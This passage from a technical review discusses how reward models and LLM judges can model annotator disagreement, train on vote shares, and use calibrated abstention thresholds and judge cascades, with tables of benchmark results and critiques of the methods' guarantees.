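| Both combined | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Both models detected the conflict between the two sets of instructions, but r² depends heavily on the model. An r² of 0.53 indicates combined data for one model and single-objective data for the other, so r² can be used to compare datasets under the same model but not to measure how much annotators disagree.

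The spread also helped avoid harmful responses. When the categorical model ranked responses to manipulative prompts by the 1st percentile of their scores, it ranked the harmful response higher 13.4% of the time, compared with 32.1% when it used the mean. Its accuracy on helpfulness stayed at 66.2%. An ordinary reward model trained on the same data ranked the harmful response higher 25.1% of the time. Neither experiment compared the predicted spread with several people's votes on the same pair.

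### Using ties and strong preferences

Zhang and colleagues adapted the mean-and-variance model to data with several annotators per pair, and made use of their ties and strength labels. Their model predicts the distribution of the score difference, rA − rB, and divides its range into regions:

- between −0.5 and 0.5, the annotator declares a tie
- from 0.5 to 1.5, the annotator slightly prefers A
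- 1.5 or more, the annotator significantly prefers A

The regions for B mirror those for A. The area under the curve in each region is the predicted share of annotators who give that label. Training minimises the Kullback-Leibler divergence between these predicted shares and the actual ones.

The regions help distinguish indifference from conflict. Suppose the average difference is 0, so that neither response is more popular. If the standard deviation of the difference is 0.4, the model predicts 79% ties, 21% slight preferences and almost no strong ones. If the standard deviation is 2, the model predicts 20% ties, 35% slight preferences and 45% strong ones.

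An annotator who likes one of two similar responses will probably like the other, so Zhang and colleagues also subtract 2ρσAσB from the variance of the difference, where ρ is a correlation that rises with the share of annotators who declared a tie. If both responses have a standard deviation of 1, a correlation of 0.5 reduces the standard deviation of the difference from 1.41 to 1. They use this correction only in training.

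A classifier trained for HelpSteer2 predicts what share of annotators would give a response each score from 1 to 5. Its measure of divisiveness is the probability of a 1 multiplied by the probability of a 5. A response with a 30% chance of each gets 0.09, while one with a 60% chance of a 1 and a 2% chance of a 5 gets 0.012.

### How well these models find contested pairs

The table gives each model's accuracy in predicting annotators' choices and its AUROC for detecting diverging pairs. For models with a single score per response, a smaller score gap indicates divergence. The mean-and-variance models combine the gap between the means with the two standard deviations.

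| Reward model | Accuracy, MultiPref | AUROC, MultiPref | Accuracy, HelpSteer2 | AUROC, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27B | 65.1% | 0.494 | – | – |
| Nemotron, 70B | 63.8% | 0.400 | – | – |
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, all votes | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Mean and variance, winners only | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
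| Mean and variance, with ties and strengths | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Classifier of scores from 1 to 5 | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

Every single-score model was slightly worse than guessing at detecting divergence. The model trained only on winners, Siththaranjan and colleagues' original method, detected some divergence but was much worse at predicting choices. Adding ties, preference strengths and the correlation restored its accuracy on choices, so a reward model can learn a variance without getting worse at picking winners.

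The improvement in detection is modest, though. Suppose that 150 of 1,000 pairs diverge, and a developer flags the 200 that a model with an AUROC of 0.65 scores as most divisive. If the scores for diverging and other pairs follow normal curves of equal width, about 52 of the 200 will diverge, compared with an average of 30 if the developer flagged pairs at random.

On MultiPref, part of the gain may also come from the choice of baseline. Nemotron's AUROC of 0.400 means its score gaps tend to be larger on diverging pairs. Treating large gaps, rather than small ones, as the sign of divergence would raise its AUROC to 0.600, close to the best distributional model's 0.615. With 500 test pairs per dataset, the standard error of these figures is about 0.03 to 0.04, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The same reversal would help little on HelpSteer2, where the single-score models would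 still be close to 0.5, so the classifier's advantage there looks real.

However, noise in the votes of small panels would keep any model below an AUROC of 1. In the earlier example, where half of the pairs split 95 to 5 and the other half 60 to 40, a model that predicted every true split exactly would detect disagreement in panels of three with an AUROC of only 0.79.

### Ordinal ratings and adaptive margins

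*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) predicts a probability for each rating on a fixed scale, much like the categorical model. It obtains these probabilities from the language model's own output tokens. The probability that A beats B is then a sum:

P(A over B) = sum over ratings s of P(A gets s) × P(B gets less than s)

The categorical model counts equal ratings as half a preference for A, but this sum leaves them out. If each response is equally likely to be rated 2 or 8, the sum is 0.25, compared with 0.50 in the categorical model. The sum therefore can't be read as the share of people who prefer A unless ties are rare.

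The paper argues that a wide distribution indicates an ambiguous comparison, and that a distribution with two peaks can represent annotators who disagree. But the training doesn't necessarily produce two peaks. According to the paper's analysis, each label pushes the winner's ratings towards the top of the scale and the loser's towards the bottom. Only conflicting labels on the same or similar pairs would keep a distribution wide. The main results are accuracies on four benchmarks, where the 32-billion-parameter version averaged 74.2% and GPT-4o averaged 71.3%. These results show that the model is good at picking winners, but they don't show that its wide distributions coincide with human disagreement.

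Another approach keeps one score per response but varies how large the gap between two responses' scores must be. An adaptive margin M changes the Bradley-Terry penalty to −log sigmoid(rA − rB − M) for a pair on which annotators chose A. With a score gap of 0.85, the penalty is 0.36 if M is 0 and 0.77 if M is 1, so training with a larger margin favors a wider gap. The margin could be set from the votes, with a large margin for unanimous pairs and a small one for divided pairs.

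Fang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *ChARM*, a reward model for chatbots that play characters, use a margin that does not depend on votes. They set a larger margin when the model predicts the winning response's text better than the losing response's. They report a 13% improvement over Bradley-Terry in ranking responses. But a pair that divides people will still get a large margin if the model predicts the winner's text much better, so this method doesn't teach the model which pairs are contested.

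Kaufmann and colleagues' ResponseRank does use the votes. At the bottom of each group of comparisons ranked by agreement, it adds an artificial item with a fixed score of 0. Suppose a group has one unanimous comparison and one divided one. The probability of the correct ranking is the chance of picking the unanimous comparison first, with each item's chance proportional to exp(score gap), times the chance of picking the divided one next:

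exp(g₁) / (exp(g₁) + exp(g₂) + 1) × exp(g₂) / (exp(g₂) + 1)

If the unanimous comparison has a gap of 2 and the divided one a gap of 0.5, this probability is 0.46. Swapping the gaps lowers it to 0.14, so training favours a larger gap where people agree. But the votes determine only the order of the gaps, so a model can get the order right and still give every winner a probability above 0.95. Kaufmann and colleagues' gain on RewardBench 2 was in accuracy, which doesn't show that the gaps match the vote shares.

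### Training a judge on vote shares

A judge already produces a probability for each verdict, so developers can train it to match the votes without changing its architecture. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single-Point Judgment*, fine-tuned two open models this way, using human labels from four datasets. Their training penalty is a weighted sum:

penalty = α × KL(vote shares, judge's probabilities) + (1 − α) × (−log of the judge's probability for the majority label)

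They found that α worked best at about 0.8 and included the second term to stabilise training. But with that term, the penalty is lowest when the judge's probabilities equal α times the vote shares plus (1 − α) times the majority label. For a 70 to 30 split and α = 0.8, the judge learns to give the majority choice a probability of 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.76, which is slightly overconfident.

To allow for small panels, Chen and colleagues also use adversarial training. Before each update, they shift the vote shares by a limited amount in the direction that most increases the judge's error, then train on the shifted shares. If the vote was unanimous, the shares can only shift towards a split, so the judge becomes less certain on such pairs, as it should when panels are small.

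The table gives the average Kullback-Leibler divergence between the human votes and Qwen2.5-7B's probabilities, where lower is better. SNLI, like MNLI, is a natural language inference dataset with five annotators per item.

| Dataset | Untrained | Majority labels | Vote shares | Vote shares with adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 2.08 | 0.72 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| MNLI | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
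| SummEval | 4.94 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| MT-Bench | 3.36 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.68 |

The untrained model's probabilities are very poor. On MT-Bench, they are worse than giving each of the three verdicts a probability of one third, which would produce a divergence of at most 1.10. GPT-4o also did worse than that, with a divergence of 2.48.

With five annotators per item, training on vote shares instead of majority labels cut the divergence by more than half. But on MT-Bench, the only one of the four datasets with preferences between responses, vote shares alone made no difference. Most comparisons in MT-Bench have only one or two votes, and with a single vote, the vote share and the majority label are the same. All of the improvement on MT-Bench came from adversarial training, which makes the judge less certain. Temperature scaling might have done the same, but Chen and colleagues did not include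 it as a baseline.

### Rewarding accurate probabilities

Li and colleagues train judges to write a number for the probability that people prefer response B. When each pair has several votes, they use supervised training. If seven out of ten votes are for B, the judge learns to write 0.7. This training makes the exact target text more probable, so when the target is 0.7, it doesn't reward 0.6 more than 0.1.

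When each pair has only one vote, the judge is trained with reinforcement learning. It writes 32 answers for each pair, and training makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely. If an answer gives a probability q that the vote is for B, its reward is 1 minus the Brier score for that vote, or 1 − (q − y)², where y is 1 for a vote for B and 0 for a vote for A. An answer without a valid number gets a reward of 0.

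It may seem odd that a judge can learn to answer 0.6 when every vote is either 0 or 1. The reason is that over many votes, a fraction p* of them will be for B. The expected cost, meaning the amount subtracted from the reward, is then:

p*(1 − q)² + (1 − p*)q² = q² − 2p*q + p* = (q − p*)² + p*(1 − p*)

Like the expected Brier score, the judge's expected loss is lowest when its stated probability q equals p*, the share of people who prefer B. If 60% of people prefer B, the expected loss is 0.24 for stating 0.6 and 0.36 for stating 0.95. If the judge were instead rewarded only for matching the vote, its best answer would be B every time.

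The judge also gets less reward when its answers vary between runs. If it states 0.3 in half of its runs and 0.9 in the other half, the average is 0.6 but the expected penalty rises to 0.33.

This result assumes that the judge is flexible enough to give the right probability for every pair and that training finds the best solution. In practice, the judge is trained on only one vote per pair and has to learn from similar pairs. If it can't distinguish pairs that split 90 to 10 from equally common pairs that split 50 to 50, its best prediction for both is the average, 70 to 30. The judge would then be calibrated over the two kinds together but wrong about each.

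Li and colleagues also tried a logarithmic reward, which has the same best answer but penalizes confident mistakes more. If the model gives B a probability of 0.95 and the vote is for A, the penalty is 3.0 with the logarithmic reward and 0.90 with the Brier reward. The Brier reward gave better results, possibly because large penalties make training less stable.

### More pairs or more votes per pair

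Li and colleagues compared the two kinds of training using the same number of labels. The supervised judges were trained on 5,000 pairs with ten votes each, and the reinforcement-learning judges on 50,000 pairs with one vote each. The test set had 1,000 pairs with ten votes each. Agreement is the share of verdicts that match the majority label. The squared error measures how far the judge's predictions are from the vote shares.

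| Base model and method | Squared error | Agreement | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, token probability | 0.116 | 80.7% | 0.129 | 0.142 |
| Gemma-2-9B, temperature scaling | 0.084 | 80.7% | 0.083 | 0.122 |
| Gemma-2-9B, supervised | 0.097 | 83.1% | 0.097 | 0.126 |
| Gemma-2-9B, Brier reward | 0.076 | 87.1% | 0.088 | 0.095 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, token probability | 0.178 | 73.8% | 0.210 | 0.213 |
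| Qwen2.5-7B, temperature scaling | 0.117 | 74.0% | 0.153 | 0.165 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, supervised | 0.114 | 82.6% | 0.134 | 0.139 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Brier reward | 0.089 | 85.8% | 0.102 | 0.110 |

The judges trained on single votes did better on every measure. This comparison changes both the data and the training method, but Li and colleagues partly separated the two by training Qwen2.5-7B with the Brier reward on the 5,000 pairs with ten votes each. That model improved on the untrained one but did worse than the version trained on 50,000 pairs, so the number of pairs matters even when the method is the same.

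There is a simple statistical reason for this. Suppose a judge has to learn the average split for some kind of pair, such as a short answer against a long one. With N votes spread evenly over n pairs, the variance of the estimated average is:

(variance of p* between pairs) / n + (average of p*(1 − p*)) / N

The second part depends only on the number of votes, while the first shrinks as the votes cover more pairs. If p* averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.3, then 50 votes on 50 different pairs give a variance of 0.005, while 50 votes on five pairs give 0.021. So it makes sense to spread the training votes over as many pairs as possible, and to save repeated votes for the test set, where they can be used to measure how well the judge predicts individual pairs.

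The training also reduced position bias. When Qwen2.5-7B stated its confidence without training, its verdict stayed the same in both orders on 49.6% of pairs. Training with the Brier reward raised this to 90.1%. Li and colleagues included each training pair in both orders, which probably accounts for some of the improvement.

### Temperature scaling as a baseline

Temperature scaling leaves the judge unchanged, but on Gemma-2-9B it had a slightly lower ECE than the best trained judge (0.083 compared with 0.088). The difference means little, because Li and colleagues left out ties and calculated ECE and the Brier score against majority labels, which penalises even a perfect prediction of the vote shares.

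The trained judge did better on squared error, which is the more relevant measure. But temperature scaling achieved about 80% of the trained judge's improvement over token probability for Gemma-2-9B, and about two-thirds for Qwen2.5-7B. Much of the original error was therefore general overconfidence, which a single constant can correct.

Unlike temperature scaling, training can reverse a judge's wrong verdicts. Training with the Brier reward raised agreement with the majority by 6 percentage points for Gemma-2-9B and by 12 for Qwen2.5-7B.

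Even the best judge's predictions were far from the vote shares. Its squared error of 0.076 corresponds to a typical error of 28 percentage points. Noise in the ten votes accounts for at most 0.025 of that squared error, so without the noise the typical error would still be at least 23 points.

### From simulated annotators to people

All the votes in these experiments came from Gemini-2.5-Flash playing seven personas. One persona, an everyday user, had four times the weight of each of the others, so it cast about 40% of the votes. The splits therefore depend partly on weights that Li and colleagues chose. If only the persona who likes concision preferred the short answer about necklaces, the expected split would be 90 to 10, and doubling that persona's weight would make it 82 to 18. Predicting these votes well doesn't show that a judge can predict how people split.

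Li and colleagues also tested the trained judges on 1,000 pairs from PandaLM, a dataset with three human experts per pair. Gemma-2-9B trained with the Brier reward matched the experts' majority on 73.2% of pairs, compared with 66.5% for GPT-4. Its F1 score was only slightly higher than GPT-4's (0.622 against 0.618). F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, and here it gives equal weight to "A", "tie" and "B", so the small gap suggests that Gemma did better on the common verdicts than on the rarest one.

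They also report that training on preference splits doesn't harm performance on questions with a correct answer. The trained Gemma-2-9B judged 46.6% of JudgeBench pairs correctly, compared with 44.6% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. However, the comparison doesn't include Gemma-2-9B before this training, so it doesn't show whether the training changed the model's accuracy.

The PandaLM test measured only agreement with the majority, but three votes per pair are enough for a more direct test. Li and colleagues could have computed each judge's Brier score against the individual experts' votes, leaving out ties, to see whether a judge that learned from personas predicts people's votes better than the same model with temperature scaling.

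## Abstaining and passing uncertain judgements on

Training brings a judge's confidence closer to how people split, but large errors remain, so developers still have to decide what to do with doubtful verdicts. The simplest rule accepts a verdict if the judge's confidence is above a threshold. Otherwise the judge abstains, and the pair gets no verdict or goes to a stronger judge or to people.

Raising the confidence threshold usually lowers both the error rate and the coverage, which is the share of pairs that get a verdict. A developer who wants at most 10% errors can't simply set the threshold at 0.90, because an overconfident judge is wrong more often than its confidence implies. The developer needs pairs with human labels to choose the threshold.

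### Searching for a threshold

Jung and colleagues use a calibration set, a sample of pairs that people have already judged. The developer chooses α, the largest acceptable share of accepted verdicts that disagree with the human label, and δ, the acceptable risk of ending up with a threshold that breaks this limit. If both are 0.1, the developer wants to be 90% sure that at most 10% of accepted verdicts disagree with the human label.

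The search starts at a very high threshold, such as 0.999, and works downwards. At each step it counts the accepted verdicts in the calibration set and the errors among them. It then calculates an upper bound on the true error rate, which is the highest rate at which that many errors or fewer would have a probability of at least δ. If the bound is no higher than α, the search moves to the next threshold. It stops at the first failure and keeps the last threshold that passed.

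A judge that makes no errors still needs at least 22 accepted verdicts to pass, because the bound does not fall to 10% until then (0.9²² is just under 0.1).

Trying many thresholds normally increases the risk that a bad one passes by luck, but testing them in a fixed order prevents this. The search can end at a threshold with a true error rate above 10% only if the first such threshold in the sequence passes its test, which happens at most 10% of the time.

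### From one judge to a cascade

Jung and colleagues extend the search to a cascade of judges, in which the cheapest judge evaluates every pair and each later judge receives only the pairs on which the earlier ones abstained. They calibrate each judge only on the pairs it receives. With three judges, each search uses δ/3 instead of δ, so the total risk of a bad threshold is still at most δ. The cascade's error rate is a weighted average of the judges' error rates, so it stays within the limit if each judge's rate does.

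They tested a cascade of Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo on the TL;DR summaries, using simulated annotators to estimate confidence. The target was 90% agreement with the majority label. They repeated the test 1,000 times, drawing 500 random pairs for calibration each time.

| Method | Coverage | Runs that met the target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo without abstention | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4-turbo, threshold of 0.90 | 89.6% | 42.0% |
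| GPT-4-turbo, threshold from the observed error rate | 57.7% | 47.5% |
| Cascade with the upper bound | 55.7% | 90.8% |

The cascade met its target about as often as promised, and the two smaller models gave 56% of its verdicts. But it gave no verdict on 44% of the pairs, so people would have to judge those if the developer needs an answer for every pair. The 1,000 runs reshuffle a single dataset, so they can't show whether the threshold would still meet the target on new data.

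Whether a cascade saves money depends on how it measures confidence. On Chatbot Arena, a version with one simulated annotator reached 80% agreement at 77.6% coverage and cost about a fifth as much as running GPT-4 once on every pair. With five simulated annotators and an 85% target, the cascade cost 2.8 times as much as running GPT-4 this way.

### SCOPE's rule

Badshah and colleagues presented a different rule, SCOPE, at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. It keeps a running total over the accepted verdicts in the calibration set. With a limit of 10%, each wrong verdict adds 0.9 and each right one subtracts 0.1. A threshold is acceptable if the total is −1 or lower, which means:

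number of errors ≤ α × number of accepted verdicts − 1

The −1 allows for one more error on a new pair. SCOPE then uses the most permissive threshold that meets the condition, even if some stricter thresholds fail it.

Badshah and colleagues tested the rule on 2,000 pairs from each of three benchmarks. They used half the pairs for calibration and half for testing, and averaged the results over 1,000 random splits. They measured confidence with BPE, which averages the judge's probabilities over both orders of the responses. The table shows the coverage with a limit of 10%.

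| Judge | MT-Bench | RewardBench | Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.6% | 59.4% | 43.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 50.4% | 89.2% | 46.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 50.2% | 98.3% | 55.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 54.3% | 93.5% | 58.3% |

The average error rate was between 9.7% and 9.9% in all 12 cases, compared with 12% to 27% when the same judges had to answer every time. Stricter limits greatly reduce coverage, though. With a limit of 5% on MT-Bench, coverage was 7.2% for Llama-3.1-70B and only 1.8% for Qwen2.5-7B.

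Badshah and colleagues also report that SCOPE accepts up to 2.4 times as many verdicts as a simpler method that picks the threshold from the observed error rate. But SCOPE used BPE as its confidence score, while the simpler method used token probability. SCOPE's condition is stricter, so with the same score it should accept no more verdicts than the simpler method. The extra accepted verdicts must therefore come from using BPE.

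### What the two guarantees promise

Suppose a judge has 200 accepted verdicts in the calibration set and the limit on its error rate is 10%. SCOPE allows 0.1 × 200 − 1 = 19 errors. Jung and colleagues' bound, with δ = 0.1 and a single judge, allows 14. If the true error rate were exactly 10%, the judge would make 14 or fewer errors with probability 9.3%, which is below δ, and 15 or fewer with probability 14.3%, which is above it. In a cascade of three judges, the bound would allow only 12 errors.

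The table gives the chance that a threshold with 200 accepted verdicts passes each test.

| True error rate | SCOPE (at most 19 errors) | Upper bound (at most 14 errors) |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 82% | 36% |
| 10% | 47% | 9% |
| 12% | 16% | 1% |

The upper bound rarely accepts a bad threshold, but it rejects a threshold with a true error rate of 8% almost two-thirds of the time. SCOPE accepts both good and bad thresholds more often.

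The two methods also offer different guarantees. Jung and colleagues guarantee that at least 90% of calibration sets lead to a threshold with a true error rate of 10% or less. SCOPE guarantees the limit only on average over calibration sets. If half of the sets led to an error rate of 8% and half to 12%, with equal coverage, SCOPE's guarantee would hold, but half of the developers using it would exceed the 10% limit.

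This matters to anyone who calibrates only once. Choosing the threshold from the observed error rate, as in the third row of the TL;DR table, also allows 19 errors in 200 verdicts, and it met the target in fewer than half of the runs. SCOPE's average error rates of 9.7% to 9.9% are so close to the limit that many individual splits probably exceeded it.

### A gap in SCOPE's proof

SCOPE's proof treats the new pair as interchangeable with the calibration pairs. This is reasonable before calibration, if all the pairs come from the same source in random order. But the threshold depends on the calibration pairs and not on the new pair, so the new pair is no longer interchangeable with them once the threshold is set.

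Related proofs usually solve this problem by using a hypothetical second threshold, chosen with the new pair included, and showing that the actual threshold is at least as safe. That argument works if the controlled quantity is monotone, meaning that it only rises or only falls as the threshold loosens. SCOPE's running total isn't monotone, because it goes down with each right verdict and up with each wrong one. Badshah and colleagues note this when they define the rule, but their proof doesn't address it.

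A simple case shows that SCOPE's guarantee can fail. Suppose a judge is equally uncertain about every pair and is wrong on 12% of them. SCOPE will accept either all of its verdicts or none. With 200 calibration pairs, the judge makes 19 or fewer errors in 16% of calibration sets, and SCOPE then accepts everything. So 12% of the verdicts SCOPE accepts are wrong, although the theorem's limit is 10%. Jung and colleagues' guarantee still holds in this case, because their method would accept verdicts after only about 1% of calibration sets, and the guarantee allows the error limit to be exceeded for up to 10% of them.

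BPE varies between pairs, and SCOPE's average error stayed below the limit in every reported test. The rule may well work whenever the confidence score is informative, but the evidence for that is experimental.

### Does agreement rise with confidence?

The threshold search works best if more confident verdicts agree with people more often. Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, question whether they do. On 500 additional AlpacaEval examples, GPT-4's agreement with people did not always rise with its confidence, whether that confidence came from token probabilities or simulated annotators. On Chatbot Arena, the same was true of Llama3-8B when its confidence came from simulated annotators.

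Jin and colleagues say Jung and colleagues' guarantee relies on this assumption, but the argument from the fixed order of tests doesn't depend on it. If the most confident verdicts contain many errors, the search fails early and the judge abstains on almost everything, which reduces coverage but leaves the guarantee intact.

To fix this, they train a small neural network to calculate the confidence. Its inputs are the probabilities the judge gives one of the two responses when the prompt contains different sets of an annotator's past choices. Training pairs a case where the judge agreed with people with one where it did not, and the network must give the first a higher confidence by at least a margin γ. If γ is 0.1, confidences of 0.70 and 0.65 still count as a mistake. A larger margin lowers the theoretical limit on errors with new pairs but is harder to achieve, so γ is adjusted during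 training.

The table compares the learned confidence with simulated annotators in a cascade of Llama3-8B, Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-OSS-120B. The target was 85% agreement and δ was 0.1. HH-RLHF is Anthropic's dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons.

| Dataset | Coverage, simulated annotators | Target met, simulated annotators | Coverage, learned | Target met, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
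| AlpacaEval | 34.1% | 90.8% | 38.4% | 94.8% |
| HH-RLHF | 31.0% | 46.9% | 36.9% | 51.6% |
| Chatbot Arena | 51.8% | 90.2% | 56.4% | 92.7% |
| TL;DR | 45.8% | 73.6% | 47.6% | 79.2% |

The learned confidence improved both coverage and the success rate on every dataset. However, at least 90% of runs should have met the target, and the share was well below that on HH-RLHF and TL;DR. In another cascade, which started with Mistral-7B, 43% to 82% of runs with the learned confidence met the target, so the rate was below 90% on all four datasets.

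Violations of monotonicity can't explain these failures if the tests run in a fixed order. Noise in the test set explains some of them, because a threshold with a true agreement slightly above 85% will sometimes score below 85% on a finite sample. If about as many verdicts were accepted in the test set as in the calibration set, this noise could lower a single judge's success rate to roughly 80%, but not to 43%. Runs in which the cascade abstained on everything might also count as failures.

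The method also requires a lot of data and compute. It uses about 3,000 additional training examples per dataset. With five annotators and five examples from each, there are 5 × 31 = 155 possible sets of examples, and the method as defined runs the judge once with each set, compared with five runs for simulated annotators.

### When new cases differ from the calibration set

Both guarantees assume that new pairs come from the same source as the calibration pairs. Jung and colleagues tested a mild violation by splitting Chatbot Arena so that no chatbot appeared in both the calibration and the test pairs. With an 85% target, the cascade still met its target in 91.0% of runs, and coverage was 55.4%, compared with 63.2% when the chatbots overlapped. The users, kinds of prompts and period were still much the same, so the test provides little evidence about a judge that is calibrated on chat and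 then used on medical advice, or one that evaluates a new model trained to produce answers the judge prefers.

Choosing which pairs to label can cause such a shift. Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*, point out that biases which cancel in a calibration sample may no longer cancel in a selected one. Suppose a judge overstates people's preference for the longer response by 10 points on casual questions and understates it by 10 points on technical ones. It could look well calibrated on an equal mixture, but if a developer then collects judgements mainly on technical questions, the judge will understate the preference by almost 10 points overall. A cascade also selects its pairs, since a later judge receives only those that earlier judges were uncertain about, which is why Jung and colleagues calibrate each judge on that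 subset.

Another difference is that Badshah and colleagues removed ties from all of their data, and Jung and colleagues removed them from TL;DR, but in real use no one can tell in advance which pairs people would call a tie. Suppose a judge that can only answer "A" or "B" is given 1,000 new pairs, of which 800 have a winner and 200 are ties. Its verdicts are accepted for 400 of the pairs with a winner, with 10% errors, and for 50 of the ties. Of these 450 accepted verdicts, 40 pick the wrong winner and 50 pick a winner where people saw none, so 20% are wrong in one of these two ways.

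Jung and colleagues did include ties in one test, on the Auto-J benchmark. When GPT-4 judged every pair without abstaining, it agreed with people on only 63.2% of them. The cascade met a target of 80% agreement in 90.2% of runs, with coverage of 42.6%. So the method can handle ties if the calibration set contains them, but coverage may be low.

A further limitation is that each Chatbot Arena pair in these tests has only one human label, so "85% agreement" means agreement with one person's choice. Suppose people split 95 to 5 on half of the pairs and 65 to 35 on the other half, and a judge predicts every split exactly. If it always picks the more popular response, it agrees with a single vote only 80% of the time on average. To reach 90%, it must abstain on four-fifths of the 65-to-35 pairs, even though its predictions for them are exact.

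The guarantee also covers only the average over accepted verdicts. In one TL;DR example, Mistral-7B was confident enough to choose between two summaries of a young man's post about building his credit rating, although only 60% of annotators agreed on the winner. In another, about a former boyfriend who had not replied to a message, every model in the cascade abstained, although 75% of annotators agreed.

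### When a stronger judge helps

Passing a judgement on to a stronger judge is worthwhile if that judge is right where the cheaper one is wrong. Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *JEV-as-a-Judge* with JEV, a commercial service from TypeSafe AI that returns a probability for each possible verdict and writes no text. JEV costs about $0.04 per 1,000 judgements, compared with about $12 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In their cascade, JEV judges each pair in both orders. If its confidence, averaged over the two orders, reaches a set threshold, its verdict stands. Otherwise, GPT-6 Astra decides without seeing JEV's answer.

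They set the threshold by comparing the cascade with GPT-6 alone, rather than by limiting errors. They run both judges on a small set of labelled pairs and choose the lowest threshold at which the cascade loses no more than two percentage points of accuracy. The simpler rule uses the observed loss, while a more cautious rule requires the upper bound of a one-sided 95% confidence interval for the loss to be within two points. With about 100 labels, the cautious rule cut the risk of losing more than two points from about 45% to about 5%.

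The first two rows of the table come from stored answers and a threshold chosen by the simpler rule. The last two come from a live test on new pairs, with thresholds chosen by the cautious rule. PPE is another benchmark of pairs with a correct answer.

| Pairs | Threshold | JEV alone | Cascade | GPT-6 alone | Escalated | Cost relative to GPT-6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench (1,340) | 0.90 | 92.8% | 93.7% | 92.4% | 25% | 27% |
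| JudgeBench, GPT-4o responses (270) | 0.90 | 81.3% | 92.2% | 93.0% | 65% | 67% |
| PPE (400) | 0.95 | 78.2% | 88.2% | 88.2% | 68% | 69% |
| JudgeBench, Claude responses (170) | 0.99 | 70.9% | 94.7% | 94.7% | 89% | 91% |

The cascade kept nearly all of GPT-6's accuracy in each case, but the saving ranged from 9% to 73%. The saving was smallest where JEV was least accurate, as it should be. The right threshold also varied widely between tasks. When GPT-5.6 Sol was the stronger judge, the simpler rule gave a threshold of 0.70 based on 96 labelled pairs, only 32 of them from JudgeBench. That threshold gained 0.8 points on RewardBench but lost 4.8 on JudgeBench.

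GPT-6 helps most on tasks that require reasoning. JEV was about as accurate as GPT-6 on chat quality and refusals, but trailed by 13 points on code, 14 on mathematics and 28 on logic puzzles. Across all 350 JudgeBench pairs with GPT-4o responses, GPT-6 corrected 60 of the 75 errors that JEV made in a single run. GPT-6 also made the other 15 errors, so no threshold for passing judgements on to it would correct them.

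The cheaper judge must also have low confidence when it is wrong. RM-Bench varies the writing style of right and wrong answers. Among the RM-Bench pairs that JEV judged with confidence between 0.90 and 0.95, it was wrong on 17% when the wrong answer was more elaborate and on 5% when the styles matched.

Escalation was of little use on one task, in which the judges had to decide, without any reference text, whether general responses contained invented facts. JEV agreed with the human labels 53.5% of the time with an average confidence of 0.91, and GPT-5.4 agreed 56.0% of the time with an average confidence of 0.96. JEV's confidence did not indicate when it was wrong, and the more expensive judge was hardly better.

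Li, Miao and colleagues scored all of these verdicts against each benchmark's own label, so their results don't show how the cascade behaves when people disagree. On such a pair, a stronger judge can at best identify the majority's choice more reliably. If people split 60 to 40, a judge that guesses agrees with a randomly chosen person 50% of the time, and one that always picks the majority's choice agrees 60% of the time. Escalating that pair therefore improves agreement by at most ten percentage points over guessing.

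### When an expert label helps

Human labels are usually the most expensive resource, so it makes sense to collect them where they will be most informative. *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* offers a way to find those cases. The judge first predicts how people will divide over an item. A statistical model then counts this prediction as a certain number of labels (this number is called the trust) and adds the real labels to it.

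Suppose the judge predicts an even split on two pairs, and its prediction counts as much as five human labels. The first pair has no human labels. The second has ten, five for each response. The best estimate is 50 to 50 for both pairs, so they have the same entropy and a rule based on entropy can't choose between them. But the first estimate is based on the equivalent of five labels and the second on the equivalent of 15. The standard deviation of the estimated share is 0.20 for the first pair and 0.125 for the second. One more label would reduce the variance about seven times as much for the first pair as for the second.

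The paper tests the method on 3,113 items from ChaosNLI, with a version of GPT-5.6 as the judge. Each item started with between zero and ten of its 100 human labels, and each rule chose a tenth of the items to receive another. Error was measured as the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted and actual shares. Choosing by epistemic uncertainty reduced this error by 15.0, which is 83% more than the 8.2 from choosing by entropy with the same number of labels.

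However, choosing the items with the fewest labels removed 14.3 units, almost as much. The model estimated that the judge was about equally reliable on every item, so items differed mainly in how many labels they already had. The result therefore supports separating ignorance from disagreement, but a developer who has no labels yet could not use label counts to choose items. The method would then need a judge whose reliability varies between items in a way the model can predict, and ChaosNLI did not provide one.

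In a second experiment, the judge was given descriptions of 500 loaded three-sided dice whose true probabilities were known. The estimated epistemic uncertainty had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the judge's actual error and only 0.08 with how evenly the die was balanced. The judge's stated confidence averaged 91 out of 100 when it had no information about the die, but 15 when the description gave the probabilities almost exactly. Escalating the cases with low stated confidence did no better than escalating cases at random. Dice are very different from preferences between responses, but the experiment shows that a rule based on stated confidence can fail badly.

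### When people really split

If a judge is unsure because people disagree, an expert label adds one more opinion to a divided set. Several labels can show that the pair is contested, but collecting more after that won't make the verdict firmer.

Escalation to experts can also mix the preferences of two populations in the final verdicts, as happens when crowdworkers supplied the calibration labels and specialists judge the escalated pairs. This is sensible when the specialists can spot an error that others miss, but harder to justify when the two responses differ only in length or tone, because a specialist's taste has no special authority there.

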